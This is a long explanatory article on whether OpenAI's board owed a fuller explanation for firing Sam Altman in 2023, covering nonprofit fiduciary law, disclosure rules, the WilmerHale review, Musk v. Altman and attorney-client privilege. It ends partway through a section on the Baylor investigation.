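# Did OpenAI owe an explanation for firing Sam Altman? What governance and legal commentators say

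## The firing, the reinstatement and what was made public

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the organisation behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave the public their reasons in two sentences. Over the next few days investors pressed for Altman's return and nearly all the staff threatened to quit. By 22 November he had his job back. As part of the settlement he accepted an inquiry into the affair, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but has not published a full report.

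Specialists in corporate governance and nonprofit law have since argued about whether the directors who fired Altman, or the ones who replaced them, owed anyone a fuller explanation. The usual rules for companies do not settle the question, because a charity controlled OpenAI in 2023.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. This corporation, OpenAI, Inc., was tax-exempt as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It had directors but no shareholders.

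Donations did not bring in enough to pay for the computing power the founders wanted, so in 2019 the organisation created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could take outside investment. OpenAI (2019) called the arrangement "capped-profit". Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own returns. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

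In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) traced how OpenAI's charity controlled its business. The charity owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran OpenAI LP as its general partner, while investors and employees held only shares in the returns. OpenAI GP also managed a further subsidiary, in which OpenAI LP held a majority stake and Microsoft a minority one. The charity's board therefore controlled all of these entities, including a business with a reported value of $80 billion to $90 billion.

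Microsoft's minority stake was 49 percent, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The stake did not come with a board seat. The journalist Lila MacLellan (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that big investors in most private companies sit on the board and have a say in how the business runs, whereas OpenAI's investors had no power at that level.

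Investors had been warned of this. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and put the charity's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, has quoted the passage on the mission at length. OpenAI eventually complained that this structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The structure was still in place during the events of 2023, and OpenAI changed it in October 2025.

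### Fiduciary duties and who can enforce them

The law imposes fiduciary duties on directors because they manage something that is not theirs. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate sensibly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the corporation and its purposes instead of for their own benefit.

In a business corporation, shareholders can enforce these duties. They can sue the directors, usually on the corporation's behalf, and they can vote them out. A charity like OpenAI, Inc. has no shareholders to do either. Its directors' duties run to the charity itself in light of its charitable purposes, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain, and those purposes stand in its founding document. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits it to researching, developing and distributing AI technology that "will benefit the public". (The Charter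 has a grander version. Fortune (2023) quoted it three days after the firing: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Humanity, however, cannot bring a lawsuit.)

Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. Two attorneys general supervised OpenAI, Delaware's because the charity had its legal home there and California's because it worked there. In California, a private person can sue in the attorney general's place, as a "relator", only with the attorney general's permission. Musk asked for this permission. California's attorney general refused, as OpenAI's lawyers told a federal court in OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

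Investors and staff had the most at stake in November 2023, but they had no shareholder rights over the charity's board. State and federal regulators had authority over the board, but Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz expected the regulators' "depleted budgets" to make effective intervention hard.

### Five days in November

Six people sat on the board that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the board's chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Removing Altman therefore took four votes, which came from the three outsiders and Sutskever.

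On Thursday evening Sutskever scheduled a video call with Altman for the next day. Altman learned on that call, around noon on Friday 17 November, that the board had fired him. The board briefed Microsoft shortly afterwards.

OpenAI (2023) announced on its website that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities. The board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The directors explained no further. They gave no example of a misleading statement and did not name a subject on which Altman had misled them. They wrote more about the qualifications of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom they made interim chief executive. They also announced that Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job. He resigned within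 hours, and several senior researchers followed.

By Saturday morning Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2023). The same day Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent staff a memo that soon leaked. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) includes the full text. Lightcap wrote that he could say "definitively" that the board had not fired Altman over "malfeasance" or any problem with the company's finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

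Lightcap was a manager, not a director, and had taken no part in the decision, so his memo deserves less weight than it was given. Many people took it as the official reason for the firing, or at least as the official denial of a worse one, and by Monday MacLellan was describing it as a statement that "the company" had released. Lightcap may well have been passing on what the directors had told him, but in the same memo he told colleagues that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that managers were still talking to the board to try to understand its reasons.

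On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Altman's allies reportedly wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing as a condition of his return. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati as chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear said he would start an investigation into the removal. Microsoft then announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team.

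The next day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised publicly for his part in the firing. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the protest "may have meant more" had it come from employees with no financial interest in the company's valuation. A share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion was pending, and Altman's removal had put it at risk.

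The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an internal inquiry into his conduct. WilmerHale began work on it in December.

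### What became public, and when

- 17 November 2023: the board's statement, with its two sentences of reasons.
- 8 March 2024: OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, including the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- May 2024: Toner's public account of why the board had acted.
- From November 2025: internal messages and other documents from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman.
- April 2026: a New Yorker investigation, which described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request.
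- April and May 2026: testimony at the trial of Musk v. Altman, by Altman, Toner, McCauley and Murati among others.

OpenAI published only the statement and the summary. The rest came out because a former director talked, a co-founder sued, and reporters got hold of documents. Most of the early commentators judged the firing in November 2023, when the available evidence was the statement, Lightcap's memo and press reports citing unnamed sources.

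### Musk v. Altman

Much of the sworn evidence about the firing comes from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from charity to business. Musk gave the organisation about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court in August, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the purpose of his donations.

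Musk began with 26 claims. Tech Brew (2026) reported that two remained when the trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust requires the recipient of a gift to use it only for a stated purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had signalled a year earlier that the case would depend on whether Musk's donations had created such a trust (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's side answered that nobody had promised to keep the organisation a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this.

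Musk used the firing as evidence of Altman's character, arguing that the board had noticed in 2023 the same deceptive conduct he was complaining of. Toner and McCauley testified about their decision. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* summarises a video deposition in which Murati described Altman as deceptive with senior leaders and as "creating chaos" among them. She also acknowledged that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive. Her evidence supports the directors' complaint about Altman's candour but leaves room for doubt about whether firing him was the right response.

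On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing. Their role was advisory, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. Fortune (2026) stressed that the jury had not ruled on the merits. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing.

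Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already hinted that an appeal would be difficult. In a post that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted, Musk accused her of granting "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet". Even a successful appeal would only revive the dispute over his donations. The judge had removed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty in May 2025, and the jury never had to decide whether a board that dismisses its chief executive must say why, so the case did not settle that question.

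### Justified, lawful, explained

Much of the commentary treats three separate questions as one. Whether the board was right to fire Altman depends on what he had done and whether OpenAI was better off without him. Whether the firing was lawful depends on the bylaws and on whether the directors met their duties of care and loyalty in reaching the decision. Whether the board explained itself adequately depends on who had a right to information and what a sensible board would have told everyone else.

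Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the directors were fulfilling their fiduciary duties if they acted because they could no longer supervise their chief executive. Someone who accepts this argument can still think the public statement was far too thin. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, expressed a similar view to MacLellan, saying the board may have made the right decision but undermined its own goals by carrying it out badly.

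The questions affect one another in practice. MacLellan observed that outsiders had so little information that they could hardly argue either way about whether the firing was right, and her experts went on to criticise the process, which they could see. The later disclosures have made it easier to argue about Altman's conduct. They bear less directly on the duty to explain, since proof that Altman misled the directors would not by itself show that they had to publish what they knew, or whom they should have told.

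## Announcing a chief executive's dismissal

Under American law, a publicly traded company must disclose when its chief executive retires, resigns or is dismissed, and the date of the departure, but it does not have to give a reason. The company reports this under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the document that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, requires for important events. It generally has four business days to file, according to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read an 8-K*. A company must also file if it removes a chief executive's duties but leaves the title in place, because SEC staff guidance (2017) treats the removal of an officer's duties as a termination.

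The rule for directors is stricter. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, or the company removes one for cause, it must briefly describe the circumstances. It must give the director a copy by the day it files the description, and it must also file any letter the director sends in reply.

Altman was both chief executive and a director. If OpenAI had been a listed company, it could have reported his dismissal as chief executive in one line, but his removal from the board might have required it to describe the dispute, depending on whether the removal counted as "for cause". *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), by the research firm exechange, notes that the SEC does not specify how detailed such a description must be. The board's complaint that Altman "was not consistently candid" might well have been detailed enough. Altman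 would have had a right to file a response alongside it.

None of these rules applied to OpenAI, because it had no publicly registered securities in November 2023. Microsoft had to file these reports, but Item 5.02 covered only its own directors and officers.

### Delaware's rule on honesty

Delaware law, which governed the charity, also lets directors say little. In the leading case, *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), stockholders of Mercury Finance, a car-loan company, alleged that its directors had inflated its results for years, reporting earnings of $120.7 million for 1996 when the true figure was $56.7 million. A lower court dismissed the case before it reached the Supreme Court of Delaware. The lower court reasoned that directors had a duty of disclosure only when they asked stockholders to vote or take some other action, which Mercury's directors had not done.

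The Supreme Court accepted that Delaware's corporation statute does not oblige directors to keep stockholders informed when they are not asking them to act. But it held that directors who do speak must be honest, and that they breach their fiduciary duties if they knowingly spread false information that harms the company or a stockholder. The court upheld the dismissal of the Mercury stockholders' suit because they had not properly set out whose losses they were suing over, but it allowed them to try again. Directors seeking a vote must give stockholders the material facts, but even they need not engage in "self-flagellation", according to Faegre Drinker's *The Duty of Disclosure*.

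OpenAI's charity had no stockholders, so *Malone* applies to it only by analogy. The analogy is fair because, as lawyers at Foley & Lardner point out in LegalTech News, Delaware courts measure nonprofit directors by standards developed for business corporations. On that basis, OpenAI's directors could say as little as they liked, as long as they did not knowingly say something false that damaged the charity.

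The board's statement about Altman's candour has held up fairly well, since several people who worked closely with him have supported it. The phrase "deliberative review process" is more doubtful. The Foley lawyers read it as a claim that the board had met its duty of care, and they thought the surprise firing and its chaotic aftermath cast doubt on that claim. Sutskever later testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. But his testimony doesn't mean that no review took place, and *Malone* concerns deliberate falsehoods.

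### How often boards give reasons

Companies that are free to withhold the reason for a chief executive's departure often do. exechange examined 2,705 departures of chief executives from companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large US listed companies, between January 2017 and December 2025. In 30.8 percent of cases the announcement gave no reason. Another 20.4 percent cited performance, more often implicitly than explicitly, and 19.4 percent referred to a succession plan already under way. IR Impact's *What do companies say when changing CEOs?* (2013) reported a similar pattern for 2012, when almost three quarters of the companies announcing a new chief executive gave a reason for the old one's departure, most often retirement.

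Those figures include ordinary retirements. *CEO Turnovers* (2021), a study in a finance journal, examined 187 forced departures from companies in the S&P 1500 index between 2003 and 2012. It found a clear reason in 115 cases: 60 concerned performance, 24 business misconduct, 14 internal conflict and 17 something else. The other 72, or 39 percent, had no clear reason. The boards themselves may have explained fewer than 115, because the study counted explanations that the press attributed to reliable sources as well as official ones.

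The same researchers compared share prices over the five days around each announcement. Companies that gave no clear reason did about 5 percentage points worse than those that gave one. Boards with embarrassing news may be the ones that keep quiet, so some of the gap may reflect what investors suspected rather than the missing explanation itself.

The results for successful chief executives are closer to OpenAI's case. About 30 percent of those forced out had beaten the market over the previous three years, and the share-price reaction to their dismissal was 4.3 points worse than for the underperformers. When a company has been doing badly, outsiders can infer why its chief executive was dismissed, but they could not do this with OpenAI because it had been doing extremely well.

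OpenAI's announcement was rather blunt by the usual standards. David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts studied 1,399 departures using exechange's data. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022), notes that boards rarely say outright that they have fired someone. Starbucks, for example, announced in August 2024 that its chief executive was "stepping down", and disclosed in a filing the next day that it had terminated him without cause. Private Company Director's *Dealing with a Forced CEO Succession* says readers often dismiss such phrases as "baloney".

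OpenAI's directors said they had lost confidence in Altman and questioned his honesty, but they gave no details that would have let anyone judge the accusation. This too has precedents. In 14 of the 44 misconduct cases that exechange recorded, the companies cited only unspecified violations of their standards. A company can usually count on its staff and investors to tolerate that, but OpenAI could not.

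### What the commentators objected to

The Foley lawyers came closest to criticizing the silence itself. They thought the directors had expected to fire Altman, publish a short statement and carry on. Because the board had no communication plan, "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" spread among employees and investors, while Altman's allies took over the story on social media. The lawyers wanted boards to prepare better by consulting lawyers, bankers and public-relations advisers before a decision of this size, and by thinking through how everyone would react. They did not argue that OpenAI should have published its evidence.

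Some of the experts who spoke to MacLellan were more concerned with who heard the news and when. Jo-Ellen Pozner objected to the Friday afternoon announcement, a traditional way to bury bad news. She said it deprived employees of conversations that might have reassured them, and "it just looks fishy". Evan Epstein, director of the Center for Business Law at UC Law San Francisco, was astonished that the board's chair had not known and that such large investors were caught by surprise, objections that a longer press release would not have addressed.

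Others blamed the board's make-up. Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who has sat on more than 25 company boards, told MacLellan that companies do better with larger boards and a broader mix of experience. In *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, Trautman and Foster (2025) criticize the announcement for its "unclear accusations", but also stress the need for professional, experienced directors. After Altman's reinstatement, the board specialists Patricia Lenkov and Greg Lau wanted the new board to have more directors, from more varied backgrounds, and a better strategy for communicating with Altman and with outsiders (MacLellan, 2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*).

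INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, from the business school INSEAD, goes furthest in excusing the directors. It describes a board "set up to fail", probably by the founders. The independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit and ended up responsible for a business inside one. Three colleagues had left without replacement, and the founders still on the board were drifting apart. A better-structured board, the article suggests, might have raised the alarm earlier, possibly by resigning. (This would have had an odd consequence at a listed company. Directors who walked out in protest would have triggered a description of the dispute, while directors who fired the chief executive could have kept their reasons to themselves.)

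Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, sided with the board. In *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional*, Skeet (2023) argued that a nonprofit board has a special duty to see that the organisation meets its mission, and has cause to act if the chief executive is not fulfilling it. She conceded that nobody outside yet knew how Altman had failed to be straightforward. Her defence therefore depended on trusting that the directors had good grounds, and even one concrete example of what he had done would have made it much easier to argue.

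Skeet also pointed out that OpenAI could not do research or deploy anything if most of its staff left. Legal duties aside, this is probably the best argument for saying more, because the directors needed employees to stay and had given them no reason to.

### What the directors said later

Toner gave her fullest public account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. For years, she said, Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She gave three main examples:

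- The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund bearing the company's name, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

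In May 2024, Toner added that two executives had told the directors in October 2023 about their own experiences with Altman and backed up their accounts with screenshots. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist, also in May 2024, that senior leaders had privately complained of "a toxic culture of lying".

Sutskever testified in the Musk lawsuit in October 2025. He had written a memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati, and he acknowledged relying on second-hand information. In March 2024, Murati had told staff that she never approached the board about Altman. She said that directors had asked for her views and that she had told them only what she had already told Altman. She was harsher on him in her deposition for the trial.

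Toner and Sutskever both explained why the directors had kept their plans from Altman. Toner expected him to do everything he could to undermine the board if he found out, so the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. These are understandable reasons for secrecy before the vote, but they do not explain the directors' silence afterwards, when Altman already knew.

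The new board rejected the criticism. Bret Taylor, its chair, responded to the podcast by saying that the WilmerHale review had found the firing was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. He also pointed to the employees' support for Altman. In The Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They added that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That helps explain why nobody treated the launch as a matter for the board, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that the board did not know about it beforehand.

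Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. In a January 2025 blog post, he called the affair a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

### The case for saying little

Boards have several good reasons to keep an announcement short. Levitt LLP's *Up to Half of Exiting CEOs Don’t Quit, They Get Fired* mentions litigation, the company's reputation and the agreements boards and departing executives often sign not to disparage each other. Such an agreement seems unlikely to have constrained OpenAI on 17 November, since these normally come out of a negotiated exit and the directors had surprised Altman with the decision.

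Defamation was a more plausible worry. A fired executive can try to prove any factual claim in the announcement false, and a lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who wins. But truth is a defence, and an American court would probably have treated Altman as a public figure, so he would have had to show that the directors knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The directors had also already taken some of this risk by publicly questioning his honesty. Leaving out examples gave him fewer claims to attack, but it also left readers unable to tell whether the charge was serious or petty.

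Protecting sources is the strongest reason for withholding the evidence. The journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, reported in 2025 that executives including Murati demanded an explanation from the directors after the firing. The directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati. They were relying on her, as interim chief executive, to calm the staff. Publishing the screenshots would have exposed her and probably discouraged others from coming forward. Sutskever's admission about second-hand information is another reason for caution, because the directors might have published claims they could not back up.

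However, this argument covers only part of what the directors knew. They knew firsthand how they had heard about ChatGPT, and ownership of the Startup Fund was a matter of record. They could have disclosed both without identifying an informant.

It is harder to assess what the directors' lawyers advised. The Foley lawyers could not tell whether the board had consulted anyone. Toner's account shows that the directors had legal advice, but not that the lawyers told them to say so little. Lawyers often recommend short statements, partly to avoid putting privileged advice at risk, but a board can state a fact without revealing what its lawyers said about it.

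The directors also faced the prospect of a lawsuit, in which an opponent would search every public statement for inconsistencies. Silence reduces that danger, but it does not keep the underlying material private, because US courts can compel the parties, and often outsiders, to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This process, called discovery, made Sutskever's account and internal messages about the firing public in Musk v. Altman. The directors had lost control of the company in five days, and their silence had delayed the disclosure by about two years.

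### An illustration: three possible announcements

Toner's examples can be used to compare statements the board might have made. The wording below is hypothetical and assumes her account is accurate.

- Bare: "Sam Altman is no longer chief executive or a director of OpenAI. Mira Murati is interim chief executive from today."
- Categorical: "The board has dismissed Sam Altman because it could not rely on what he told it about product launches, his outside interests and safety procedures."
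- Specific: "The board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Mr Altman did not tell us that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. He repeatedly gave us inaccurate information about safety processes."

A bare announcement would have met the SEC's rule on chief executives, had the rule applied to OpenAI. It would also have given Altman almost nothing to sue over and left the most room for a quiet settlement. But it would have persuaded nobody that the board was right, and people would have guessed at fraud or worse. They did that anyway, which is why Lightcap's memo denying "malfeasance" spread so widely.

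With the categorical version, the directors would have told Microsoft, reporters and regulators what kind of problem they had found, without naming an informant. They could also have ruled out financial wrongdoing, if they were sure there was none, instead of leaving that to Lightcap. Altman could still have denied everything, and employees who wanted evidence would still have had none. The real announcement fell between the bare version and this one, because it accused him of a lack of candour but did not say what about.

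The specific version carries the most risk, and its three examples are not equally strong. Altman could have answered that ChatGPT was a minor research release, and anyone might have asked why the directors had waited a year to object. The directors would also have had to admit that they had not known about the launch of their own organisation's most famous product. OpenAI later said that it had put the Startup Fund in Altman's name temporarily, for convenience, and that he had no financial interest in it. The safety claim was the most serious, given OpenAI's mission, but the hardest to prove without disclosing internal documents and perhaps the names of staff.

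The specific version might have persuaded nonprofit lawyers and regulators, since all three examples concern a board's ability to supervise its chief executive. It would at least have given Skeet something to defend. Employees would probably have been harder to persuade, because many admired Altman and stood to gain from the pending share sale. Some might have hesitated before signing the letter if they had read about the safety processes, but a year-old complaint about Twitter probably wouldn't have stopped many of them.

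## Recording and publishing an outside investigation

The directors who took over OpenAI in November 2023 had to run an inquiry into the dispute over Altman. The outgoing directors had demanded it as a condition of leaving, the journalist Ronan Farrow explained in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (April 2026). OpenAI had already reinstated Altman, so the findings could only support or undermine that decision.

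Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, two of the three directors, interviewed several law firms. On 8 December they chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Taylor and Summers also oversaw the review as its special committee. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI announced three months later that the review was complete.

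### What OpenAI published

The findings appeared in an announcement of about 800 words, which also introduced three new directors and changes such as a whistleblower hotline. OpenAI wrote that "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the firing, but did not explain what had caused the breakdown. Gerut (2024) noted the omission the same evening in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*.

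WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, had accurately given the board's decision and its reasons. This finding does not quite confirm the accusation, because the directors could have honestly reported a reason that was wrong. OpenAI did not say in the summary whether Altman had misled the board.

Another finding, which Taylor later cited in reply to Toner, was that the board had not fired Altman over concerns about safety, the pace of development, finances or the company's statements to outsiders. Lightcap had issued a similar list of denials the day after the firing. The finding could reassure investors because it made it much less likely that the board had discovered a fraud. But it is consistent with the former directors' allegations, which were about what Altman had told the board itself.

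The summary's most specific criticisms are of the old directors. They expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The special committee then recommended that the full board endorse the return of Altman and Brockman, and expressed full confidence in both. OpenAI attributed that confidence to the committee, not to WilmerHale. The full board had three members at the time, two of whom made up the committee.

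### "Did not mandate removal"

The Japan Times (2024) reported that the review had "cleared" Altman of any wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. This is close to the summary but sounds more like an acquittal. Gerut made a stronger and different claim, that the review had found the board should not have fired him.

The phrase can reasonably be read as favorable to Altman. Lying to the board is among the worst things a chief executive can do, because directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. On this view, if WilmerHale had found serious lies, it would have concluded that he had to go.

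Serious dishonesty does not oblige a board to fire a chief executive. Delaware law leaves the choice of chief executive largely to the directors' judgement, and a board might reasonably keep a dishonest one if most of the staff would leave with him. Very little conduct therefore mandates removal. A finding that a chief executive's conduct did not mandate removal does not establish that he was honest.

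Judging by the phrase, WilmerHale did not think that keeping Altman would itself breach the directors' duties, as it might have if he had been stealing from the charity. The phrase fits less grave misconduct of any kind, whether petty evasions or serious lies. It also suited both boards, because it was consistent with the old board's right to fire him and the new board's right to keep him.

Testimony from the Musk trial suggests what the wording could cover. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. WilmerHale may have considered this minor, considered it serious but not enough to require his removal, or never heard about it. The published summary is compatible with all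 three.

### Findings without a report

Farrow and Andrew Marantz found in their New Yorker investigation that WilmerHale had given its findings only in oral briefings, with no written report behind the summary. Farrow told The Verge that many legal experts he had spoken to found this extraordinary, and that it shocked many people at the company. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with his account, since it mentions several briefings of the special committee but no written report. The Japan Times nevertheless attributed the findings to "a report".

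Accounts differ on who else heard the briefings. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received one. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called that a lie. Farrow thought Altman's claim appeared to be untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. The contradiction comes from one unnamed source, but Farrow also said some board members were already complaining that the briefing should have happened, which they probably would not have done if they had received it.

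The special committee therefore has to defend its apparent decision not to have a report written, as well as its refusal to publish one. If Farrow's source is right, that decision left the directors who came later to supervise Altman without access to the evidence about whether his previous supervisors could trust him.

The nature of the allegations was another reason to write them down. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow had found no single smoking gun behind the firing, only an accumulation of small episodes. Such a pattern is much harder than a single event to describe to a successor on the board, or to assess, without the dates, the messages and Altman's replies laid out together. Farrow wants stricter rules requiring a written public record of internal investigations like this one.

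### Privilege and waiver

OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement for publishing only a summary. It did not mention attorney-client privilege or promises to witnesses. Other people offered those defences, some before the review had properly begun.

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said boards favour law-firm investigations because privilege covers the problems they identify. He added that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interests. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, disagreed in OpenAI's case. Regulators were already looking at its partnership with Microsoft, and Park thought secrecy would make OpenAI seem to have "something to hide".

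The legal defence starts with *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The Supreme Court held that privilege protected notes and memoranda from interviews that a company's lawyers had conducted while investigating illegal payments. Lawyers cannot give sound advice until they know what happened, so privilege extends to what employees tell them for that purpose. Privilege protects the communication, not the underlying facts. If Altman told a director something untrue in 2022, privilege could cover what the director later said about it to WilmerHale, but Musk's lawyers could still question that director under oath about what Altman had said.

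For an inquiry to be privileged, legal advice has to be one of its main purposes. This is usually easy to show, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire doubted that a lawyer's reports for a school were privileged, because they seemed to consist largely of facts gathered from witnesses. An opponent of OpenAI could have tried the same argument. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law that the review felt "more like a showpiece" for investors and employees.

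Work-product protection separately covers material that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, such as interview notes. An opponent can get the factual parts by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to find the same information elsewhere. Courts protect the lawyers' opinions more strongly.

A company can lose these protections by disclosing part of the material. Traditionally, someone who reveals a significant portion of a privileged communication waives the privilege for everything on the same subject, because it would be unfair to publish the flattering parts and hide the rest. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a) limits this for disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. In those cases, the waiver extends to undisclosed material only if the waiver was intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and fairness requires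 considering them together. The rule's wording does not cover posting a summary on a website or giving a report to a state attorney general.

OpenAI could not safely have shown a report to a regulator in confidence either. In *Pacific Pictures Corp., et al. v. USDC-CALA* (2012), published by Justia, the Ninth Circuit refused to recognise "selective waiver", which would let a party show privileged documents to the government and keep the privilege against everyone else. A lawyer who worked with the heirs of Superman's creators had let federal prosecutors see privileged documents, and DC Comics then sought them for its own lawsuit. A letter from the prosecutors about confidentiality did not preserve the privilege. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) notes that nine other federal appeals courts had already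 rejected selective waiver and only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it.

These rules give a company good reasons not to publish a report, but weaker reasons not to write one, because keeping it in the committee's files does not waive privilege. Lawyers who prefer to report orally worry that a written report could leak, that stockholders could demand it, or that a judge could decide the company had waived privilege.

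OpenAI has since faced that last risk in a copyright lawsuit. A magistrate judge found that the company had waived privilege over its reasons for deleting two datasets of books. A district judge threw out the finding in February 2026, JD Supra's *IP Hot Topic* reported.

### Thirteen pages at Baylor, 315 at General Motors

Baylor University in Texas hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton in 2015 to examine how it had handled reports of sexual assault. In May 2016 the university published thirteen pages of findings and ten of recommendations. Ten women sued Baylor soon afterwards and asked for the material behind the findings.

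In *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University*, Judge Pitman (2017) ruled that Baylor had waived attorney-client privilege over the entire investigation. Baylor argued that it had released only facts, but it had presented them as Pepper Hamilton's findings, which revealed what its people had told the lawyers. Baylor regents had also quoted text messages from the investigation in another lawsuit. Work-product protection still applied, so the interview notes stayed private, but Baylor had to hand over the names of the people interviewed and the documents it had given the firm.

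Three years later Baylor lost most of that protection too, because it was defending itself with the same investigation and the resulting reforms. Presnell on Privileges' *Major Decision—Court Orders Baylor to Produce Lawyers’ Internal Investigation Work Product* (2020) reports that the court ordered Baylor to produce almost all of the firm's work, including witness interviews and emails with the lawyers.

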